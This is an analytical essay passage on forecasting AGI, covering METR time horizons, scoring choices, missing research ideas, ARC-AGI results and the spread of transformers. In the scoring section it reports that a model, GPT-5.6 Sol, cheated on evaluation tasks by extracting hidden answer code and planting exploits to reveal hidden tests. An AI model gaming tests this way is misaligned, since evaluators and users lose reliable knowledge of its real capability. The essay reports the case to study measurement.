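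The horizon has risen from minutes to many hours in about three years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

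METR distrusts those values because it has too few long tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best systems now fail very few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. METR's enlarged collection needed a warning after just over three months.

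Seven doublings would take a 16-hour horizon to 2,048 hours, close to a working year of about 2,000 hours. In January, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, while Wiblin gives four months since mid-2024.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
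| 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

If the horizon starts at 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach a working year around the end of 2027, the summer of 2028 or the end of 2029, a spread of two years that depends on the doubling time. The starting level matters less, because halving it adds only one doubling, while a slower rate lengthens every doubling. At a doubling every four months, using the upper end of METR's interval instead of the lower moves the date by less than a year, even though the upper end is more than six times the lower.

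The required success rate matters too. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours. Reaching a working year at 80% success would then take nine doublings, or three years at one doubling every four months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results from newer tasks. METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. According to figures from the news site The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

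If those second-hand figures are right, a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview with a doubling every four months gives a similar date. The agreement is mildly reassuring because METR has replaced the long tasks, which were in shortest supply, though the new tasks' lengths are again partly estimates.

### Whether growth keeps its shape

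METR compared several curves with its data from 2019 to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, and small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The good fit so far therefore does not rule out a later slowdown.

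Even the past rate depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, for a largely overlapping set of AI systems. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the rate, because a 20% cut at the end of two years of growth would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

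Growth could also speed up. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which would require doublings to eventually come faster and faster. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of the 28 they would take at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, seven doublings take 38 months. There is little data on how the pace will change, and in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

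The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a job for three years without supervision, or it might need the same regular feedback a manager gives an employee. The METR author says there is no right answer, because the tasks he was describing involve no back-and-forth with a person. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon might therefore be able to replace an employee, or it might only be able to finish an extremely long programming exercise.

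### How scoring changes the result

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee, and reasonable changes to the analysis shift the central estimate of 12 hours substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left those out, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

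In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Both changed because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

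The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Tasks whose length has been overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest, so the horizons of the best systems are probably too high. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the amount. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons, and most results stayed within the published intervals. The chart can also be biased downward, because METR does not test every new system and its results can lag behind the best AI available.

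In its January update, METR removed 15 coding tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. Such faults can cause a correct solution to fail or a wrong one to pass. They matter most for measuring very high reliability. If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible to pass, even a perfect system scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero.

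Cheating caused the widest spread of values for a single system. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. The model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer in one task, and in others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

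| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. Each way of scoring cheating has a fault. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a loophole. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

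METR treated none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgement about one model, but because it relies on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

### The steadier Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has moved more steadily than METR's results for individual models. It combines many benchmarks, so a faulty test or cheating in one of them has less effect. Its pace changed markedly only once, in September 2024, when, according to Wiblin, progress became two to three times as fast. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

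Naam's rule of thumb is that, among the systems METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. A doubling every four months therefore corresponds to about 15 points a year, and a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes the relationship still holds for tasks longer than METR could measure reliably.

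One company's progress can speed up even if the best systems overall are not improving any faster. METR's November estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace relies on the company's internal index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with competitors. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Most AI benchmarks have the same weakness, so combining more of them does not remove it.

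### The gap between tests and real work

METR's critics and its own staff agree that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites several differences that METR had listed: a program scores the work, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

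His complaint about the sample casts more doubt on the level of the horizon than on its growth. If METR's workers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors confined to the longest tasks would be more serious, because only recent systems can complete those tasks. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of its longer tasks lack measured human times.

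The people whom METR times are also new to the code they work on. Wiblin says that someone who knew the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time. Measured against such a person, a 16-hour horizon would be 1.6 hours. That is 3.3 doublings shorter, or about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks done by reading and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential growth across fields. If the horizon in a field that far behind kept doubling every four months, it would reach today's software horizon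 in about two years.

Naam doubts that it will for real work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters derive from the Epoch index are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. If people who know the work are ten times as fast as METR's testers, that explains most of the difference, but the horizons still differ by a factor of three or four.

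By itself, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's case for much later dates depends on his finding that the OpenAI horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That is a short period for judging a trend. The results could also look flat if OpenAI's staff gave harder work to better systems, which would keep the success rate low even as the AI improved.

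METR's November results are separate evidence of a gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that AI companies train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics, and judgement is much harder to train this way. Companies can also train on any automatically scored test, so such benchmarks tend to overestimate performance on other tasks.

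The METR author notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are damaging and hard to detect. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

### What evidence would settle it

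In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss what might settle the question. Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time because the data arrive slowly and people do not want to suffer from the system's mistakes. He distinguishes capability from reliability. A research assistant can be useful even if it makes errors that would be unacceptable in an agent spending a customer's money.

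Cotra thinks much of the unreliability may come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from a few examples. An AI that learned these from games, code and simulations might not need much practice in each job. In her illustration, ten million attempts at video games could reduce the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Reliability could then improve in many jobs at about the same time.

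Narayanan and Cotra disagree mainly about how well skills learned in artificial settings carry over to real ones. Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and drafting an effective legal complaint. A reliable shopping agent would also persuade him, even if too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. So would a general personal assistant that worked well enough for him to want to use it by 2025 or 2026. His view would gain support if every new job continued to need its own large supply of real examples. Cotra hopes he is right, because serious harms would then appear first in smaller forms.

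Researchers outside the companies cannot easily run these tests, because to tell whether an AI has transferred a skill they need to know what it trained on, and companies do not tell them. They may not learn much from products either. Cotra fears that companies will use their best systems mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into assistants for the public. A lack of good assistants would then not prove that AI was far from being able to do the work. Narayanan considers this unlikely, because he thinks AI has to learn through use. But he said his views would change substantially if records showed AI companies deferring to their own systems across broad areas, including purchasing.

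The coding agents that impressed programmers in late 2025 do not settle the disagreement, because companies had trained them intensively on coding. The figures from OpenAI and Google are closer to the internal records Cotra wanted, but they mostly cover work on AI itself. METR saw more detailed records at Anthropic for its November review. According to Infobae, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

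## Whether essential ideas are still missing

A conceptual barrier is a research problem that more computing power, data or engineering cannot solve without a new idea. Anyone who projects METR's time horizon forward to a working year assumes that no such barriers remain, or that researchers will keep getting past them as quickly as they have since 2019. Sceptics can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect AGI much later, because they think it requires something nobody yet knows how to build.

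A missing idea could hold back AI progress, and so could a shortage of chips, data or engineers. If a company with unlimited chips, data and engineers still could not build something with today's methods, building it requires a new idea. Shortages are easier to forecast than new ideas, because companies order chips and plan data centres years in advance.

A shortage of data can also create the need for a new idea, because companies that run out will need a method that learns more from less. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the 2026 panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building AI with ever more computing power and data. The panel thinks this approach is running short of new, high-quality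 data, and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to depend on better algorithms, more compact models and letting AI reason for longer.

### Why missing ideas are hard to date

In September 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed. The experiments used far more energy than they released, and bigger machines of the same kind would not have changed that.

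Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, soon thought of a way round the problem. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep going. But he did not know which element would do this. He searched for five years without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium atoms had split, and within months physicists showed that the splitting released spare neutrons. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

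Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, but he was proved wrong about atomic power within a decade. Szilard was right that it was possible, but he lost hope in the same week that fission, the process he was missing, was discovered. Neither man could tell from the state of research how much time was left.

Ideas can also take far longer than experts expect. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion power within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion.

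Predicting when AGI will arrive is even harder, because nobody can list everything that is missing, whereas Szilard could at least describe what he was looking for. A list of open problems in AI includes only those that someone has noticed, and solving the last of them may expose another. The necessary idea may also already exist in another subfield, unused.

### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that the ideas AGI needs arrive at random, one every five years on average, and that AGI follows as soon as researchers have the last one. If a single idea is missing, the chance that it arrives within t years is:

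P = 1 − e^(−t/5)

The chance that a missing idea has been found reaches 50% after about 3.5 years. This median wait is shorter than the five-year average because a few very long waits raise the average. If AGI needs several ideas and each depends on the one before, the waits add up.

| Ideas still missing | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |
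| Three, in sequence | 5.5 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| Three, if researchers can look for all of them at once | 3 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| One or three in sequence, equally likely | 1 year | 8 years | 22 years |

If a single idea is missing and has not arrived after five years, the median remaining wait is still 3.5 years. For someone unsure how many ideas are missing, though, the delay is evidence of a higher number. Suppose that one and three are equally likely at the start, and that five years pass without AGI or any sign of how many ideas researchers have found. The chance that three were missing at the start rises from 50% to 71%, and the median remaining wait falls only from 7.8 years to 7.2.

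The model also shows how people who agree about the trends can disagree about the date. Extending METR's latest figures gives a working-year time horizon around the middle of 2028. If everything except new ideas is ready by then, a forecaster who thinks no idea is missing would expect AGI in 2028. Counting from November 2026, one missing idea moves the median to spring 2030, and three in sequence move it to 2040. The chance that the missing ideas arrive in time for AGI in mid-2028 is 27% if there is one and under 1% if there are three.

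The rate of one idea every five years is only an illustration. It roughly fits the gaps between the deep-learning breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 and models trained to reason at length in 2024. A different list of advances would give a different rate, and if ideas came every ten years, all the waits in the table would double. The model also treats every idea as equally hard and unrelated to the others, although one discovery may solve several problems. It leaves out growth in the number of researchers and the possibility that AI will supply ideas itself. It also leaves out the time needed to build something once the idea exists, which for the Chicago reactor was almost four years after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

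### The case that ideas are missing

The most quoted evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted among its community for a March 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the industry for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work. TechSpot, a technology news site, relays his comments from *New Scientist*.

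The survey had 475 respondents, according to AAAI (2025). Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. Respondents could skip topics, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8%, or about 160 people, thought that at least half of the techniques in an AI with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind used before modern neural networks.

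The 76% figure is little help in predicting dates, because a respondent could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were new. Respondents may have disagreed about whether training a model to do this counted as scaling or as a new approach, and opinions may have changed since.

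AAAI's own panel was less definite than the survey. Its chapter on reasoning leaves open whether AGI needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods. In the chapter on robots, the panel argues that an AI cannot learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, because it mostly picks up correlations, whereas an AI that acts can test what causes what. But the panel also says there that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level robots.

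Yann LeCun, who helped to invent deep learning, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that an intelligent machine needs a "world model", which predicts the results of possible actions in abstract terms and lets the machine plan. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and LeCun thinks making them larger will not give them such a model. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

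LeCun's paper also raises the problem of data efficiency. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while AI systems have usually needed far more examples than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by studying 971,000 games between humans. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play. Inefficient learning matters less in programming, where a company can generate millions of practice exercises, than in work like corporate mergers, where it cannot generate millions of examples. It may therefore delay AI in some jobs and hardly affect others.

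Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training, is the most common candidate for a missing idea. A language model's network normally stays fixed after training. The model can use information given to it during a conversation, but that information doesn't carry over to the next one unless software supplies saved notes. This limitation was one reason Karpathy thought, in October 2025, that AI agents would need another decade. He told Patel that nobody could tell an agent something and expect it to remember, as an employee would.

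*Continual Learning*, a researcher's 2025 blog post, argues that this gap undermines AGI forecasts. People can extend the performance curves for language, vision and reasoning, but continual learning shows no measurable progress, so nobody can predict when it will arrive. If AGI requires it, the post concludes, "any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion". This applies to late dates as much as early ones, because the lack of a trend gives no reason to expect a long wait.

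Experts disagree even on whether continual learning is progressing. In 2021 an earlier AI100 panel reported "significant advances" over the previous several years, including networks that learned a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* cites systems that switch parts of a network on and off, imitating a process in the brain. The panel cautioned that these methods had worked only in restricted settings, such as video games.

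Unreliability is another possible barrier. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel that he did not expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, it would be because people still had to check every answer. LeCun put a similar concern mathematically in talks that year. If a system has a chance e of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)^n. With a 0.1% chance of error at each of a thousand steps, it succeeds 37% of the time.

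METR's results do not fit LeCun's formula well. If errors just accumulated, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6, which completes half of 12-hour tasks, would complete 25% of 24-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve puts those rates at about 40% and 82%. The model does better on long tasks than the formula predicts and worse on short ones. This suggests that its success depends more on the kind of task than on the number of steps.

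Other tests also show uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet a top model reads analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Training on more pictures of clocks would probably fix that failure, so fixing it hardly requires a new idea. Progress would be harder if companies had to find and fix every such gap separately, because jobs involve many small skills that no benchmark covers.

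### The ARC-AGI tests

People who doubt these barriers reply that AI overcame earlier ones through scale and new training methods. ARC-AGI is the best series of tests for checking this. The AI researcher François Chollet began it in 2019 to measure whether AI could work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples, an ability he thought it lacked. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

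For several years, results on ARC-AGI-1 supported the sceptics. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, recorded 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for the much more capable GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in March 2025. Reasoning models scored in single digits on it at first but passed 50% before the end of the year.

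Both camps can cite the o3 result as evidence. Larger models of the old kind had made almost no progress, as the sceptics expected. The jump came from training a model to reason at length before answering, a new method but one built on existing language models. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which may explain part of the gain. The most natural reading is that an essential idea was missing and researchers found it within a few years.

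ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan their moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score in the benchmark's launch paper was 0.5%.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

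| System, 2026 | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands Agents' own harness and figure) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The most widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows how much the harness matters. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

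The difference between harnesses suggests that much of the apparent barrier was an engineering problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score rose when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. That is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a model that looked far below human level in July could already play the games and mainly needed a better way to keep track of them.

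Engineering of that kind cannot explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the Standard harness, because the conditions were the same for both models. OpenAI may have found a new idea, applied known methods on a larger scale, or trained the model on similar games. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra. The difference matters for forecasts because the trend can continue without a breakthrough if known methods were enough, but further progress may depend on finding another new idea if Astra needed one.

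The test may also not measure what it was meant to. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize accepts that they are less complex and open-ended than the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It considers Astra a major step forward but does not call it AGI. Its next benchmarks may test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

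ARC Prize had also been wrong about which ability AI would continue to lack. Before the launch, it expected AI to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when it succeeded. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This weakens the claim that AI always needs far more experience than people to learn something new. However, the count includes only actions inside the game, not the enormous amount of data Astra was trained on beforehand.

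The way Astra played also bears on continual learning. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and planned its moves from those notes, which let it learn during a game without any change to its network. Nobody knows whether this method would work for an employee's first year, when the notes would have to cover thousands of people, habits and exceptions. If it does, engineers may get round the barrier Karpathy described without solving continual learning as researchers usually define it.

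### How many breakthroughs AGI needs

Karnofsky (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described two possibilities for how diverse the necessary advances would be. Each intellectual skill might need its own algorithm, so that reading scientific papers and choosing good research questions would be separate problems, or a few general methods might bring rapid progress across a very wide range of skills. He thought that existing knowledge of AI and the brain was compatible with either.

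Karnofsky thought it a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. He relied mainly on the technical advisers Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. They and three other researchers drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI could not do. It was not clear that the list was long, many of the problems seemed as if they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error.

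He acknowledged that his advisers were friends of his and early in their careers, not a representative sample of the field, and that there might be many core problems they had not thought of. He concluded that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, was at least 10%.

Researchers have largely solved one of the problems Karnofsky named. He warned that unsupervised learning, in which an AI learns without human-labelled examples, might prove very difficult and cause a dramatic slowdown. Researchers introduced the transformer a year later. By 2021, as AI100 reported, transformers trained to fill in missing words had become the standard approach to language. This training needs no human labels because the text itself contains the right answers.

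The 2021 panel then named common sense as the missing ability, and took it to include unspoken knowledge of the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to draw analogies. The panel wrote that AI was still very far from human abilities in all of these and might never reach them without closer contact with the physical world. It set no test for success, so people can still argue about whether common sense was a barrier and whether AI has overcome it.

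Even so, the 2021 panel expected too little from existing methods. Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, says the 2026 report reviews the panel's predictions and examines why people in the field underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the creative industries, mathematics and software development among the fields AI is transforming that people had thought were beyond its reach.

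The past ten years are therefore evidence for Karnofsky's second possibility, at least for work done with text, code and mathematics. A single family of methods has improved all three without a separate algorithm for each. The evidence is weaker for physical work and for learning on the job.

It is debatable whether the transformer and reasoning training count toward Karnofsky's one to three breakthroughs, since both are built on deep learning and may not be comparable to it in scope. If neither counts, one to three may still be missing, and the waiting-time model gives a median of anywhere from 3.5 to 13 years. If both count, at most one of the three is left, which would mean a median of 3.5 years. But Karnofsky offered the range as a possibility worth taking seriously, not as an upper limit, so more could be missing even then.

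## Knowledge split between subfields and companies

Nobody who forecasts AGI sees all the evidence, because researchers follow their own subfield more closely than others and AI companies keep many of their results private. A forecaster may predict AGI too late because they missed an advance, or too early because they missed an obstacle that people in a neighbouring subfield have known about for years. If someone could combine all the evidence, it might narrow down the date considerably.

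### What specialists miss

People who know one part of AI well may judge the whole field by it. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reported two forecasts from 2018. Ray Kurzweil expected machines as intelligent as people by 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought they might arrive by 2200, and that the machines of 2029 would be about as smart as a mouse. Kurzweil was extrapolating exponential growth in technology, and he blamed his colleagues' later dates on "engineer's pessimism". Brooks had spent decades building robots, which have improved far more slowly than software.

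The forecasts of two famous people are weak evidence that a forecaster's specialty determines the forecast. Armstrong's corrected data are only slightly stronger evidence. They showed that AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so their expectations may have led them to the specialty.

A specialist can also be right about one subfield and wrong about AGI. Suppose that AGI needs three abilities, and that experts in each correctly estimate a 50% chance that theirs will be ready by 2034. If the three advance independently, the chance that all of them are ready by then is 12.5%, a quarter of what an expert would estimate by using his own subfield as a guide to AGI. If one method drives all three, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. A specialist can just as easily predict AGI too late.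 A roboticist might give a very late date because robots are clumsy, although an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs without a body.

Advances that would work well together can also sit in separate subfields for years. By the late 1980s, researchers had neural networks that could learn to recognise handwritten digits. Chip companies later developed fast graphics processors for video games, and in 2009 vision researchers released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto combined all of these and won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Someone who followed only one of these lines of work in 2010 would have had little reason to expect that result. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the long neglect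 of neural networks to gatekeeping against unpopular research.

Subfields can also use the same term differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, whether people can train it for any task, and how well it handles data it did not see in training. Most papers do not define the term, even when their argument depends on it. A claim that a system is "general" may therefore be true in one subfield and misleading in another. Scores are also hard to apply across subfields. METR's time horizons are far shorter for operating a computer screen than for writing software, so a forecaster who knew only the software figure would have a poor idea of the other.

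### How the transformer spread

In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate languages. Earlier translation systems worked through a sentence word by word. The transformer compares every word with every other word at once, a technique called attention, which makes it much faster to train on many chips. Its parts came from two subfields. Translation researchers had introduced attention in 2014, and image researchers had developed the shortcuts between its layers in 2015.

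The design took about three years to challenge convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image and were the standard method in vision. In October 2020 another Google team cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed these to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them when trained on 300 million. The 300 million images belonged to a private Google collection, so outsiders could not repeat the largest test.

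Attention reached biology at about the same time. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which used attention, won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, with a median score of 87 out of 100 on the hardest ones. The best entry two years earlier, also from DeepMind, had used convolutional networks and scored about 60. DeepMind had also changed much else, including how the system represented geometry, so attention explains only part of the improvement.

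In 2021, researchers applied the transformer to control by treating a sequence of moves and rewards like a sentence and predicting the next move. A year later, DeepMind trained one transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, from captioning pictures to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. These results showed how widely the design applied, but robotics has not sped up as visibly as language or protein research.

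The inventors foresaw part of this. Their 2017 paper ended with plans to try the transformer on images, audio and video, but it did not mention proteins or robots. Most vision researchers kept their convolutional networks until 2020, although the paper had been public since 2017. According to the 2026 AI100 report, experts underestimated how far the transformer would go even after it had spread.

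A forecaster who had read the paper in 2017 would still have had to guess that the design would work on images if trained on enough of them. Reading outside one's subfield would have helped, but nobody had yet run the decisive experiment, so some of what looks like poor communication was a lack of evidence.

### How separate the subfields are

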